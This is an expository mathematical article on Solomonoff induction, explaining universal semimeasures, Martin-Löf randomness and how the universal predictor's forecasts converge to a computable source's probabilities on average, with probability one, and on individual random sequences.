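# Convergence of universal semimeasures on individual random sequences, and what it means for prediction by universal agents

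## Universal semimeasures, random sequences and four meanings of convergence

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. A predictor sees the symbols of a sequence one at a time and, before each new symbol, assigns a probability to each possible value. The theory's central function, usually written M, combines all the hypotheses that a computer program can express and gives more weight to the simpler ones. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that M's predictions approach the true probabilities with probability one whenever a computable random process generates the data. This result allows exceptions whose total probability is zero. In 2004, Hutter and Muchnik resolved an open problem by showing, in *Universal Convergence of Semimeasures on Individual Random Sequences*, that for some versions of M the exceptions can include sequences that pass every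 effective test of randomness.

### The prediction problem

Suppose each day brings either rain (1) or sun (0). Every evening a forecaster looks at the whole record so far, a string x of 0s and 1s, and announces a probability of rain for the next day. In *Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Hutter (2005) uses this example to define the aim of the theory, which is that the announced probability should be close to the true probability of rain given x.

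A source μ gives the true probabilities, where μ(x) is the probability that the sequence starts with the finite string x. The function μ is a *measure* if the empty string has probability 1 and μ(x0) + μ(x1) = μ(x) for every x, where x0 and x1 are x followed by a 0 or a 1. A fair coin corresponds to the measure λ, with λ(x) = 2⁻ⁿ for each string of length n. The predicted probability that the next symbol is a, given x, is μ(a|x) = μ(xa)/μ(x). Multiplying these predictions along a string gives the probability of the whole string, and much of the theory relies on this identity.

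The forecaster does not know μ. The theory assumes only that μ is *computable*, meaning that some program can calculate μ(x) for any x to any precision. It does not assume independence, so tomorrow's rain may depend on the entire past. The theory also covers deterministic sequences such as the binary digits of π, for which μ assigns probability 1 to every initial segment. Computability is still an assumption about the world, and in *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) considers it hard to evaluate.

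### Why a universal predictor loses probability

The obvious approach is to give every computable measure a positive weight, with the weights summing to 1, and predict with the weighted sum ξ. This mixture *dominates* every measure ν in it, which means that ξ(x) ≥ w·ν(x) for every string x, where w is ν's weight. Because w does not depend on x, the bound holds with the same factor however long the data are. Most proofs in the field rely on this property.

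The plan fails because no computable predictor dominates all computable measures. Given any computable predictor p, we can build a sequence bit by bit, at each step computing p's probabilities for the two symbols and appending one to which p gives at most one half (or slightly more, since a program may only be able to approximate these probabilities). This sequence is computable, so the measure that gives probability 1 to all its initial parts is computable too. But p gives the first n bits a probability of at most roughly 2⁻ⁿ, which eventually falls below any fixed w > 0, so p does not dominate the measure. Sterkenburg traces the argument to Hilary Putnam, who used it in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's program of inductive logic.

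Ordinary computability theory has a similar difficulty. No program can list exactly those programs that halt on every input, but listing all programs, including the ones that hang, is easy. Prediction theory takes the same way out and admits incomplete objects. A *semimeasure* is a function ν that gives the empty string probability at most 1 and satisfies ν(x0) + ν(x1) ≤ ν(x). Probability may disappear on the way down the tree of strings, as it does here:

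```
                    (empty)  8/8
                  /              \
            0  4/8                1  3/8         lost: 1/8
           /      \              /      \
      00  2/8   01  2/8     10  1/8   11  1/8    lost: 1/8
```

After a 1, this semimeasure predicts a 0 with probability 1/3 and a 1 with probability 1/3. The remaining third is assigned to neither symbol. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, call this a "probability leak", and one can interpret it as the probability that the sequence stops. Sterkenburg is unconvinced by such interpretations and regards semimeasures mainly as a formal device for obtaining a class of functions that has universal members.

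The remedy also weakens the computability requirement. A semimeasure ν is *lower semicomputable* (older papers say "enumerable") if a program, given x, can print an endless sequence of nondecreasing lower bounds that converge to ν(x). In general, one cannot tell from these bounds how far they still are from ν(x). If ν is a true measure, however, the probabilities of all strings of the same length as x sum to 1, so lower bounds on the others give an upper bound on ν(x), and the two bounds converge. Every lower semicomputable measure is therefore computable, and the weaker requirement admits new functions only among semimeasures that are not measures.

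### Two ways to build M

A *universal semimeasure* M is a lower semicomputable semimeasure that dominates all lower semicomputable semimeasures. Leonid Levin showed around 1970 that such functions exist, and there are two standard ways to construct them.

One way to get a semimeasure is to feed coin flips to a monotone machine. Such a machine reads a stream of input bits and writes a stream of output bits, and it never changes a bit it has written. The semimeasure ν(x) is the probability that the output starts with x. The tree above shows ν for a toy machine that uses three flips. The machine prints 00 if its input begins with 00, 01 if it begins with 01, 10 if it begins with 100, and 11 if it begins with 101. On 110 it prints a single 1 and then runs forever without printing more, and on 111 it prints nothing.

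Now replace the toy by a universal machine U, whose input begins with a description of some monotone machine and continues with that machine's own input. M(x) is the probability that U, running on coin flips, prints an output that starts with x. As a formula,

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits and the sum runs over the minimal programs p for x: those that make U print x at the start of its output, while no shorter initial part of p does. Short programs contribute most. A 10-bit program adds about a thousandth to M(x), a 100-bit program about 10⁻³⁰. To get lower bounds on M(x), run all finite inputs in parallel and add the right power of one half whenever a new one prints x.

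The other construction is a weighted sum over all lower semicomputable semimeasures, M(x) = Σ w(ν)·ν(x). The weights are w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν), the Kolmogorov complexity of ν, is the length of the shortest program for ν. This *universal mixture* works where the mixture of computable measures failed, because a program can list all the lower semicomputable semimeasures, with repetitions, which makes the sum lower semicomputable too. M dominates each ν, with M(x) ≥ w(ν)·ν(x), because no term of the sum is negative. In Bayesian terms, each ν is a hypothesis with prior probability w(ν). After the data x, its weight is w(ν)·ν(x)/M(x), and M's prediction is the average of the hypotheses' predictions under these updated weights.

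The constructions agree because U's input has two parts. The first coin flips pick a machine and the later flips serve as its input, so the output of U follows a weighted sum of the output distributions of all monotone machines. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* explains that these distributions are exactly the lower semicomputable semimeasures. The weight of ν in this sum is the probability of picking a machine that generates ν, which need not equal 2^(−K(ν)).

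So "M" is the name of a family of semimeasures. Any two universal semimeasures dominate each other, so their values on a string differ by at most a bounded factor. But a bounded factor in M(x) does not determine the prediction M(xa)/M(x). Sterkenburg reports that for any two predictors built in these ways, there are sequences on which their predictions do not converge to each other. In what follows, M stands for any universal semimeasure unless the text names a particular one.

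No M is computable, because M dominates all computable measures and the argument with the computable sequence shows that no computable function can do this. No M is a measure either, because a lower semicomputable measure would be computable. In the machine version, the leak occurs because some programs print x and then halt, or keep running without printing anything more. Hutter (2005), in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, notes that one can rescale M into a proper measure, but the result is no longer lower semicomputable.

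The predictions M(a|x) are harder to approximate than M itself, because each is a quotient of two numbers that a program can approach only from below. The estimate rises when the bound on the numerator improves and falls when the bound on the denominator improves. The predictions are still *limit-computable*, meaning that a program can produce estimates that converge to the true value, but these estimates may rise and fall along the way.

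### What makes a single sequence random

A fair coin gives every string of 100 flips the same probability, whether the string alternates perfectly or looks like noise, so probability alone does not separate typical sequences from untypical ones. Requiring a typical sequence to have every property that holds with probability one would rule out all sequences, because differing from a given sequence is such a property, and that sequence lacks it. In 1966 Per Martin-Löf avoided this problem by admitting only tests that a program can carry out.

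A Martin-Löf test for μ is a program that lists strings at each level k = 1, 2, 3, …. The sequences that begin with a string on list k must have total μ-probability at most 2⁻ᵏ. A sequence fails the test if, at every level, one of its initial parts is on the list. It is *Martin-Löf random for μ*, or μ-random, if it passes every test. For a fair coin, one such test lists strings with more than 60 percent 1s, starting from a length that grows with k to keep the probabilities within the bound. Any sequence whose share of 1s exceeds 60 percent infinitely often fails this test. Because they pass all such tests, random sequences obey the law of large numbers and finer laws such as the law of the iterated logarithm.

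The sequences that fail a given test have probability at most 2⁻ᵏ for every k, so together they have probability zero. There are only countably many programs, so there are only countably many tests, and a countable union of sets of probability zero has probability zero. The set of μ-random sequences therefore has probability one. For a fair coin, each individual sequence has probability zero. This is consistent because there are uncountably many random sequences, and probabilities add up only over countable collections.

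Levin replaced the tests by a single inequality in 1973. A sequence ω = ω₁ω₂ω₃… is μ-random exactly when some constant c satisfies

M(ω₁…ωₙ) ≤ c · μ(ω₁…ωₙ) for all n.

Hutter and Muchnik (2006), in *On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences*, define a sequence as random under μ if the ratio M/μ stays bounded along it. We can picture this ratio as the capital of a gambler who starts with at most one unit, bets at odds that are fair under μ, and divides each stake in the proportions that M predicts. The capital stays below some ceiling on a random sequence, but eventually exceeds any given amount if the sequence has a pattern that a program can exploit.

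The inequality and the tests are equivalent. If the capital passes 2ᵏ somewhere along ω, then ω begins with one of the shortest strings x for which M(x) > 2ᵏ·μ(x). None of these strings extends another, so their M-values sum to at most 1 and their μ-probabilities to at most 2⁻ᵏ. A program can find them by waiting for the lower bounds on M to rise, so they form list k of a legitimate test. If the capital grows without limit, ω has a prefix in every list and therefore fails the test.

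Conversely, given any test, let ν(x) be the sum over k of 2ᵏ/(k(k+1)) times the μ-probability that a sequence begins with x and with a string on list k. The bounds 2⁻ᵏ ensure that ν(x) ≤ 1, and ν is a lower semicomputable semimeasure. Along a sequence that fails the test, ν eventually exceeds every constant multiple of μ, and so does M, because M dominates ν.

The *randomness deficiency* of ω measures how large the gambler's fortune grows. It is the binary logarithm of the supremum of M(ω₁…ωₙ)/μ(ω₁…ωₙ) over all n, and it is finite exactly when ω is μ-random. By the argument about shortest strings, a deficiency above 10 has probability at most 1/1024, and one above 20 has probability less than one in a million. Choosing a different M changes deficiencies by at most a fixed amount. The alternating sequence 0101… has infinite deficiency under a fair coin. If a 20-bit program prints the sequence,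 M assigns at least 2⁻²⁰ to every initial segment, so the ratio to λ is at least 2⁸⁰ after 100 flips.

Randomness in this sense is relative to a source, and a μ-random sequence need not look irregular. For example, if a source produces a 1 at step n with probability 1/(2n³), whatever came before, then the sequence 000… has probability of about 0.45, so it is random for this source even though it is computable.

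### Four ways for errors to vanish

Let zₜ be the prediction error at step t, for instance the difference between the next symbol's probability under M and under μ. The error is random because it depends on the past data. "The errors go to zero" can mean several things. Below, E denotes the expected value under μ.

| Mode of convergence | Requirement |
|---|---|
| In the mean | E[zₜ²] tends to zero |
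| In mean sum | E[zₜ²], added over all t, has a finite total |
| With probability one | The sequences along which zₜ tends to zero have total μ-probability one |
| On every random sequence | zₜ tends to zero along each μ-random sequence |

Convergence in the mean is too weak for a forecaster who sees only one sequence. Suppose that the error at step n is 1 with probability 1/n and 0 otherwise, independently of all other steps. The mean squared error is 1/n, which tends to zero. The probability of no error from step m through step N is the product of the factors (1 − 1/n), which equals (m − 1)/N. For any m this tends to zero as N grows, so with probability one the errors never stop. They do become rare, with about 14 expected in the first million steps and about seven more before the billionth.

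If the probability of an error at step n is 1/n² instead of 1/n, the probabilities have a finite sum of about 1.64, and the expected number of errors from step 1,000 onward is about 0.001. Poland and Hutter give the general argument. The probability that zₜ² reaches ε at any step from n onward is at most the sum of the probabilities for each of those steps, which is at most 1/ε times the sum of E[zₜ²] from step n onward. If the whole series has a finite sum, this tail goes to zero as n grows. Convergence in mean sum therefore implies convergence with probability one.

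The finite total also limits how often a predictor makes large errors. If the total is C, the expected number of steps with an error larger than ε is at most C/ε², and the probability that this number exceeds C/(ε²δ) is less than δ. With C = 10, the expected number of errors larger than 0.1 is at most 1,000, and the probability of more than 100,000 is below one percent. Hutter warns that the finite total does not imply a rate of convergence, since errors need not shrink steadily and a burst of them can occur late, whatever the value of C.

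Neither convergence with probability one nor convergence on every random sequence implies that the sum of squared errors is finite. For example, an error of exactly 1/√t at every step t converges to zero on every sequence, but the squared errors, 1/t, add up to infinity.

Convergence on every random sequence implies convergence with probability one, because the random sequences have total probability one. The converse also fails here, even when the expected sum of the errors is finite. Suppose α is a sequence that is random for a fair coin, and the error at step t is 1 if the first t − 1 flips agree with α and 0 otherwise. The flips agree with probability 2^(−(t−1)), so the expected total error is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2. But on α itself the error is 1 at every step. The example is artificial and relies on an α that no program can compute.

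### The symbol that occurs and the symbols that do not

A prediction is *on-sequence* if it concerns the symbol that comes next and *off-sequence* if it concerns any other symbol. For binary measures, this distinction hardly matters when we look at the difference between two predictors' probabilities. Each predictor's probabilities sum to 1, so an error on one symbol implies an equal and opposite error on the other. M's probabilities, however, sum to less than 1. If M's probability for the symbol that occurs is correct, its probability for the other symbol cannot end up too high, but it may stay too low by the amount that M's total falls short of 1.

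Even without a leak, the ratio of predicted to true probability can grow without limit while the difference shrinks to zero. Hutter gives an example with two hypotheses, under which a 1 appears at step t with probability 1/(2t³) and 1/(2t²) respectively. Let the 1/(2t³) hypothesis be true, give both weight one half, and let the data be all zeros. The zeros never rule out the false hypothesis, whose weight settles at about 0.44. At step 1,000 the mixture gives a 1 a probability of roughly 2 × 10⁻⁷, where the true value is 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. The difference is negligible and still shrinking, but the ratio is above 400 and grows in proportion to t. For the zeros, which are on-sequence, the ratio tends to 1. Hutter and Muchnik show that M's ratio for the missing 1 also grows without limit on this source. That growth would matter to a forecaster pricing insurance against the rare symbol. Because off-sequence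 ratios can diverge in this way, results about ratios cover only on-sequence predictions.

### The question

For a computable μ and a μ-random sequence ω, let Rₙ be the ratio M(ω₁…ωₙ)/μ(ω₁…ωₙ), the gambler's capital after n symbols. Dominance keeps Rₙ above a positive constant, and Levin's condition keeps it below another. The ratio of M's on-sequence prediction at step n to the true one is Rₙ/Rₙ₋₁. If Rₙ converged, this ratio would tend to 1 and M's on-sequence predictions would converge to the true ones.

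Rₙ converges with probability one. Along a particular random sequence, however, the definitions guarantee only that Rₙ stays between two bounds. A bounded quantity can alternate forever between 1 and 2, and the quotient of successive values would then alternate between 2 and 1/2. Ming Li and Paul Vitányi's standard textbook on Kolmogorov complexity contained a proof of convergence, but Hutter pointed out that it assumed that the limit exists. This reopened the question of whether M's predictions converge to those of μ on every μ-random sequence. A positive answer would have been natural, since M itself can be used to define which sequences are random.

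## Solomonoff's theorem: convergence on average and with probability one

The question about individual random sequences matters because M's guarantee for typical data is so strong. Solomonoff's 1978 theorem puts a finite bound on a universal predictor's expected total error over an infinite sequence. The bound depends only on the weight w with which the predictor dominates the true source, and the proof requires little beyond this dominance.

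### What Solomonoff proved

Solomonoff worked with binary sequences and with a version of M that leaks no probability. At each step, this version divides M(x0) and M(x1) by their sum, so that the two predictions add up to 1. The division can only raise the predictions, so the normalized predictor M′ dominates μ with a weight at least as large as M's. In 2008 Solomonoff, in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, restated the theorem. If a computable measure μ generates the data, then

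Σ E[(M′(1|x) − μ(1|x))²] ≤ ½ ln(1/w),

where ln is the natural logarithm, x is the data before each step, and the sum runs over all steps. If the shortest program for μ has k bits, w is roughly 2⁻ᵏ and the right-hand side is about 0.35k. A source that takes ten times as many bits to describe has a bound ten times as large.

Péter Gács later extended the theorem to the unnormalized M, and Hutter extended it to any finite alphabet. M can give μ a smaller weight than M′ does, which makes the error bound larger, and Solomonoff took this as a reason to normalize. But a larger upper bound does not necessarily mean larger errors.

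Solomonoff also concluded that the errors must decrease faster than 1/n, because their total does not grow with the length n of the data. This is true only in the sense that the expected squared errors cannot stay above a fixed multiple of 1/n forever, since the sum of 1/n over all n is infinite.

### From dominance to a finite total

In 2003 Hutter, in *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction*, derived a version of the theorem that uses the *Hellinger distance* between the two predictions. At step t, after the data x, this distance is

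hₜ = Σ (√M(a|x) − √μ(a|x))²,

with one term for each possible symbol a. It is a squared quantity, and it reacts more strongly to errors near 0 and 1 than to errors in the middle of the scale. A distance of 0.01 corresponds to a forecast of 60 percent where the true probability is 50 percent, or to a forecast of 99 percent where the event is certain.

Let μₜ and Mₜ be the probabilities that μ and M gave to the symbol that actually occurred at step t. Multiplying the predictions along a string gives the probability of the string, so dominance implies

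ln(μ₁/M₁) + … + ln(μₙ/Mₙ) = ln(μ(ω₁…ωₙ)/M(ω₁…ωₙ)) ≤ ln(1/w).

Each term on the left measures how much better μ predicted than M at one step. A term is negative when M gives the next symbol a higher probability than μ does. Negative terms can offset positive ones, so the inequality does not force the terms to become small.

Averaging removes the negative terms. Given the past x, the expected value of the term at step t is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* (KL divergence),

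dₜ = Σ μ(a|x) · ln(μ(a|x)/M(a|x)),

which is never below zero. Suppose the source is a fair coin and M predicts heads with probability 0.6 and tails with probability 0.3, losing the remaining 0.1. The term is −0.18 if heads comes up and 0.51 if tails does, so the average is about 0.16. The expected sum of the divergences up to step n equals the expected value of the logarithm above, and therefore cannot exceed ln(1/w), whatever n is.

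It remains to show that hₜ ≤ dₜ. For any positive number r, ln r ≤ r − 1. Setting r = √(M/μ) gives ln(μ/M) ≥ 2 − 2√(M/μ). Multiplying by μ and adding over the symbols then yields

dₜ ≥ 2 − 2 Σ √(μ(a|x)·M(a|x)).

Expanding the squares in hₜ gives the sum of μ's predictions, plus the sum of M's predictions, minus the same 2 Σ √(μ·M). Neither sum of predictions exceeds 1, so hₜ is at most the right-hand side. The bound holds despite the leak, which only makes M's sum smaller. In the coin example, hₜ is 0.03 and dₜ is 0.16.

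Together, the steps give the theorem in the form that later work uses:

E[h₁ + h₂ + …] ≤ E[d₁ + d₂ + …] ≤ ln(1/w).

This is convergence in mean sum, so the distances hₜ tend to zero with probability one. The differences between M's and μ's predicted probabilities do too, for every symbol, both on-sequence and off-sequence, because the difference between two probabilities is at most twice the difference between their square roots.

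The proof uses only the fact that M dominates this particular μ, not that M is universal. A mixture of two hypotheses therefore satisfies the same bound if one of them is true. Because M is universal, it satisfies the bound for every computable source, with a w that depends on the source.

Convergence alone requires a weaker condition than dominance. Sterkenburg derives it for mixtures of measures from a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins, which requires only that the mixture give positive probability to every event that has positive probability under μ. Dominance also requires a fixed factor w, and it gives a numerical bound on the total error.

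### A sharper bound on the total

A bound on the average leaves room for sequences with much larger totals. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity with average C exceeds 100C with probability at most one percent, and from the average alone one cannot do better. In 2004 Hutter and Muchnik proved a stronger statement about the Hellinger sum H = h₁ + h₂ + …:

E[exp(½H)] ≤ 1/√w.

The exponential gives enormous weight to large values of H, so a finite average means that large values must be very rare.

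The proof uses a third predictor R, a device that Hutter and Muchnik took from Vladimir Vovk. R gives each symbol a probability proportional to √(μ(a|x)·M(a|x)). To make these numbers sum to 1, R divides them by their total Nₜ. The comparison of hₜ with dₜ has already shown that hₜ ≤ 2 − 2Nₜ. Hence Nₜ ≤ 1 − hₜ/2, which is at most exp(−hₜ/2). Multiplying R's predictions along a string x of length n gives

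R(x) = √(μ(x)·M(x)) / (N₁·…·Nₙ) ≥ √w · μ(x) · exp(½(h₁ + … + hₙ)),

where the inequality also uses dominance in the form M(x) ≥ w·μ(x). Now add this up over all strings of length n. The left side sums to 1, and the right side sums to √w times the expected exponential. Dividing by √w gives the bound for every n, and therefore also for the infinite sum.

The tail bound follows from Markov's inequality. If H is at least ln(1/w) + c, then exp(½H) is at least e^(c/2)/√w, which is e^(c/2) times the largest value its average can have. So

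P[H ≥ ln(1/w) + c] ≤ e^(−c/2).

Hutter and Muchnik report that the factor ½ in the exponent essentially cannot be improved, because with any larger factor the expectation can be infinite for M and some computable source. In *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors*, Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013) state the result as a guarantee that H is at most ln(1/w) + 2 ln(1/δ) with probability at least 1 − δ.

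### A source with weight 2⁻¹⁰

Suppose w = 2⁻¹⁰, as in a universal mixture when the shortest program for the source has 10 bits. The expected Hellinger sum over all time is then at most 10 ln 2, or 6.93. Each step with a distance of at least 0.01 adds at least 0.01 to the sum, so the expected number of such steps is at most 693. For a fair coin, these are the steps at which the forecast is off by about ten percentage points or more.

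With c = 10, the tail bound shows that H reaches 16.93 with probability at most e⁻⁵, or about 0.7 percent. Markov's inequality applied directly to the average gives a weaker bound of 41 percent. The probability that the distance is at least 0.01 on 1,693 or more steps is also at most about 0.7 percent.

| Program length | Bound on the expected sum | Expected steps with distance ≥ 0.01, at most | Sum that H exceeds with probability at most 1% |
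|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 6.93 | 693 | 16.1 |
| 100 bits | 69.3 | 6,931 | 78.5 |
| 1,000 bits | 693 | 69,315 | 702 |

The margin for bad luck is 9.2 in every row because it depends on δ, not on w. For complex sources, almost all of the guaranteed limit comes from the length of the program, which depends on the choice of M. Twenty extra bits add 13.9 to the bound, which triples it for the simplest source in the table but barely changes it for the last one.

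The KL divergences have a weaker tail bound. Lattimore and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, their sum for a Bayesian mixture is at most

e · ln(6/δ) · (ln(2/δ) + ln(1/w)).

For w = 2⁻¹⁰ and δ = 0.01, this comes to 213, compared with 16.1 for the Hellinger sum. Some of the gap is unavoidable, as they show with a mixture of a fair coin and a source that always produces 1s. If the coin is the true source, both hypotheses have weight one half, and the first ten flips are all 1s, the mixture gives a 0 on the next flip a probability of about 0.0005. The KL divergence is then 3.1 and grows by about 0.35 with every further 1, while the Hellinger distance is 0.55 and cannot exceed 0.59. A run of n 1s has probability 2⁻ⁿ but produces a KL total of order n², so rare runs increase the KL sum far more than the Hellinger sum.

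### Decisions and approximate predictors

People usually use forecasts to make decisions, such as whether to carry an umbrella. Suppose that each decision leads to a loss between 0 and 1, and that two people always minimize their expected loss, one using M and the other the true probabilities. Hutter (2007) shows in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* that the square roots of their total expected losses differ by at most √(2 ln(1/w)), which is 3.72 for w = 2⁻¹⁰. If the person using the true probabilities expects a total loss of 100, the person using M expects at most about 188. If the first expects 10,000, the second expects at most about 10,760, which is less than eight percent more. The relative difference tends to zero as the first person's total expected loss grows without bound.

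These results hold for the exact M, which cannot be computed. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) bound the error of a predictor that only approximates a mixture of measures. They are motivated by language models, whose training on many kinds of data pushes them toward such a mixture without reaching it. If the total KL divergence of the approximation from the mixture is at most η bits, the predictor's expected total squared error on a source with weight w is still finite, but may include an extra term of order η/w. For w = 2⁻¹⁰ and η = 0.1, their bound is about 123, compared with 6.93 for the exact mixture.

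The extra term reflects error that actually occurs for infinitely many computable sources. Li and Teng take a deterministic source and a beginning of its sequence to which the mixture gives a small probability q. They then replace the next N forecasts along the sequence with coin flips. This adds at most qN bits of divergence, because the beginning rarely occurs under the mixture, but on the sequence itself each replaced forecast adds ½ to the squared error. With q = 2⁻¹⁰, 102 forecasts can be replaced for a divergence of about a tenth of a bit. Averaged over all sources according to their weights, the extra error is only of order η. An approximation can thus have a small average error and still predict badly on a particular source with a small weight. This matters because Solomonoff's theorem is attractive mainly for covering each source separately.

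### Convergence in ratio

Gács proved that M's on-sequence predictions also converge in ratio: with probability one, Mₜ/μₜ tends to 1.

Gács's proof uses the gambler's capital M(ω₁…ωₙ)/μ(ω₁…ωₙ). This capital is never negative and never rises on average, so by a theorem of Joseph Doob it converges to a finite value with probability one. Dominance keeps the limit at or above w, so the ratio of successive values, Mₜ/μₜ, tends to 1.

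Hutter found a more elementary proof that also limits the number of errors. Given the past, the expected value of (√(Mₜ/μₜ) − 1)² is a sum over the symbols that μ considers possible, and each symbol contributes

μ(a|x) · (√(M(a|x)/μ(a|x)) − 1)² = (√M(a|x) − √μ(a|x))².

This is the symbol's term in hₜ, so the expected total of these squared relative errors is at most ln(1/w), like the Hellinger sum. For w = 2⁻¹⁰, the expected number of steps at which Mₜ/μₜ lies outside the range from 0.81 to 1.21 is at most 693.

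The factor μ(a|x) weights each symbol's error by its probability, so the theorem ensures that the ratio converges on-sequence but not elsewhere. A huge relative error in the probability of a symbol that almost never occurs adds very little to the average. For example, if the source produces a 1 at step n with probability 1/(2n³), M's ratio for the symbol 1 diverges along the sequence 000…. A program that prints n − 1 zeros and then a 1 needs little more than a description of n. Hutter and Muchnik note that M gives this string a probability of 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor, where K(n) is the length of the shortest program for n. Since K(n) is at most 2 log₂ n plus a constant, M gives a 1 after n − 1 zeros a probability of at least a constant times 1/n². The ratio to the true probability therefore grows at least in proportion to n, and is larger still when n has a short description, as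 powers of two do.

This does not conflict with the theorem. The numbers 2^(−K(n)) add up to at most 1 over all n, so the excess probability M assigns to a 1 adds only a finite amount to the Hellinger sum. M assigns some probability to the pattern breaking at each describable moment, but the total is small enough that the forecasts still converge in difference.

### Computable sequences have no exceptions

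The result is stronger when the source is deterministic. Suppose that μ gives probability 1 to every initial segment of a single computable sequence α. For every number x between 0 and 1, 1 − x ≤ −ln x, so the errors satisfy

Σ (1 − M(αₜ|α₁…αₜ₋₁)) ≤ −Σ ln M(αₜ|α₁…αₜ₋₁) ≤ ln(1/w).

The second inequality holds because the product of M's predictions is M(α₁…αₙ), which is at least w by dominance. The bound involves no expectation, and it limits the errors themselves rather than their squares. There is also no exceptional set, because M converges on α and α is the only μ-random sequence. Any other sequence departs from α at some point, after which μ gives it probability zero and M does not, so the ratio M/μ is infinite and the sequence is not μ-random.

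With w = 2⁻¹⁰, the total error on α is at most 10 ln 2 ≈ 6.93. Each step at which M assigns the correct symbol a probability of one half or less adds at least ln 2 to the middle sum, so there can be at most ten such steps, one for each bit of the program. The value M(α₁…αₙ) never increases with n and never falls below w, so it converges to a positive limit. As Hutter points out, M therefore eventually assigns a probability close to 1 to any stretch of the future of α, however long.

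For binary sequences, no predictor can do much better on every sequence. Any predictor that names one symbol at each step gets all of the first k bits wrong on at least one sequence that consists of k arbitrary bits followed by zeros. Each of these sequences has a program only slightly longer than k bits. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, explain that each step reveals at most one bit of information about the source.

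The bound can be far too loose for larger alphabets. Chernov and colleagues consider a sequence that repeats the same complex color image forever, where each symbol is an image of 512 by 512 pixels. Describing the image takes about 6.3 million bits, so the bound allows millions of errors, although any sensible predictor would expect the same image again after a few repetitions. They instead bound the errors that remain after l symbols. The expected total of these errors is at most ln 2 times the number of bits needed to describe μ to someone who has seen those symbols, plus a constant and a term for describing l. After one image, describing μ takes very few additional bits, and the bound on all later errors shrinks to a constant.

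M also converges to μ on any computable sequence α that is random for a stochastic source μ. By the argument above, M's predictions along α tend to 1. Since α is random for μ, μ(α₁…αₙ) is at least M(α₁…αₙ) divided by a constant, which keeps it above some positive number. The true probabilities of the successive symbols must then tend to 1, so M agrees with μ in the limit. The sequence 000… in the example with 1/(2n³) is of this kind. M can therefore fail to converge on a random sequence only if the source is stochastic and the sequence is incomputable.

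### What "probability one" leaves unsaid

A theorem that holds with probability one does not tell us whether M converges on any particular sequence of fair coin flips, and neither does the tail bound. If M fails to converge on a sequence, that sequence has an infinite Hellinger sum, so for every c it belongs to a set whose probability is at most e^(−c/2). The probabilities of these sets approach zero as c grows, but some sequences may belong to all of them.

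A forecaster cannot tell from observation whether a sequence is one on which convergence fails. After any finite record, convergence has probability one over the continuations that μ allows. Even a long series of good or poor forecasts does not settle whether the forecasts will converge.

One can sometimes specify exactly which sequences a "with probability one" result holds for. *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures* (2025) does this for computable measures, characterizing Martin-Löf randomness, among other notions, by whether the measures' forecasts come to agree. M is not computable, so such a result does not apply to it directly.

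On a random sequence, the ratio M/μ stays bounded but, as Chernov and colleagues note, M's predictions may still oscillate around the true ones. With a fair coin, for instance, M could give the symbol that occurs a probability of 2/3 at every odd step and 3/8 at every even step. The two errors cancel, since 2/3 times 3/8 is 1/4, the true probability of two flips. But the KL divergence, which averages over both outcomes of each flip, would be at least 0.03 at every step, so the sum of the divergences would be infinite. The theorem therefore limits such behavior to a set of sequences with probability zero, but leaves open whether that set contains a random one.

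## Computable predictors: convergence on every random sequence, without universality

Solomonoff's theorem leaves open how M behaves on an individual random sequence. But if μ and ρ are computable measures and ρ dominates μ, then ρ's forecasts converge to those of μ on every μ-random sequence. The proof does not apply to M because it needs a program that computes both sets of forecasts, and no program computes M's.

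### From an average to every random sequence

Let w be the weight with which ρ dominates μ. Then the expected value of the Hellinger sum H = h₁ + h₂ + … is at most ln(1/w). Because both measures are computable, a program can calculate each distance hₜ from the data before step t and keep a running total, which never decreases.

This turns H into a Martin-Löf test. For each k, the program lists every string along which the running total passes 2ᵏ·ln(1/w). By Markov's inequality, the sequences that begin with a string on list k have total probability at most 2⁻ᵏ, as a test requires. If H is infinite on a sequence, the sequence has a prefix on every list, so it fails the test and is not μ-random. H is therefore finite on every μ-random sequence, so the forecasts converge there, both on-sequence and off-sequence.

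Hutter and Muchnik prove a general lemma of this kind that also bounds the size of the sum. Let F be a nonnegative function of infinite sequences that a program can approximate from below, and let its expected value under μ be at most ε. Then every sequence ω satisfies

F(ω) ≤ C · ε · 2^(K + d(ω)),

where K is the length of the shortest program that describes μ, F and ε, d(ω) is the randomness deficiency of ω, and C is a constant that does not depend on any of them.

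To prove this, let ν(x) be the μ-average of F/ε, counting only the sequences that begin with x. The average over all sequences is at most 1, so ν is a semimeasure, and it is lower semicomputable because F is. M therefore dominates ν with a weight of about 2^(−K). Now suppose that the first n symbols of ω already guarantee that F is at least some number Fₙ. Then ν(ω₁…ωₙ) is at least μ(ω₁…ωₙ)·Fₙ/ε, and dominance gives

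Fₙ ≤ C · ε · 2^K · M(ω₁…ωₙ)/μ(ω₁…ωₙ).

The last ratio never exceeds 2^(d(ω)). Letting n grow completes the proof.

With F = H, the lemma bounds the Hellinger sum by a constant times 2^(d(ω)), so each additional bit of deficiency doubles the bound. Hutter and Muchnik obtain a much better bound for a computable mixture by choosing F = exp(½H), whose expected value is at most 1/√w. Taking logarithms then gives

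H(ω) ≤ ln(1/w) + 2 ln 2 · (K + d(ω)) + constant.

A deficiency of 20 bits now adds 27.7 to the bound instead of multiplying it by a million. A forecaster still cannot calculate the bound, because no program computes K or d(ω). Data can show that a sequence's deficiency is large but never that it is small.

### Vovk's criterion

Convergence does not require dominance. Vladimir Vovk, in *On a Criterion of Randomness* (1987), proved that the predictions of two computable measures P and Q converge along any sequence that is random for both. This covers the previous case, in which ρ dominates μ, because M ≤ c·μ then implies M ≤ (c/w)·ρ, so every μ-random sequence is also random for ρ.

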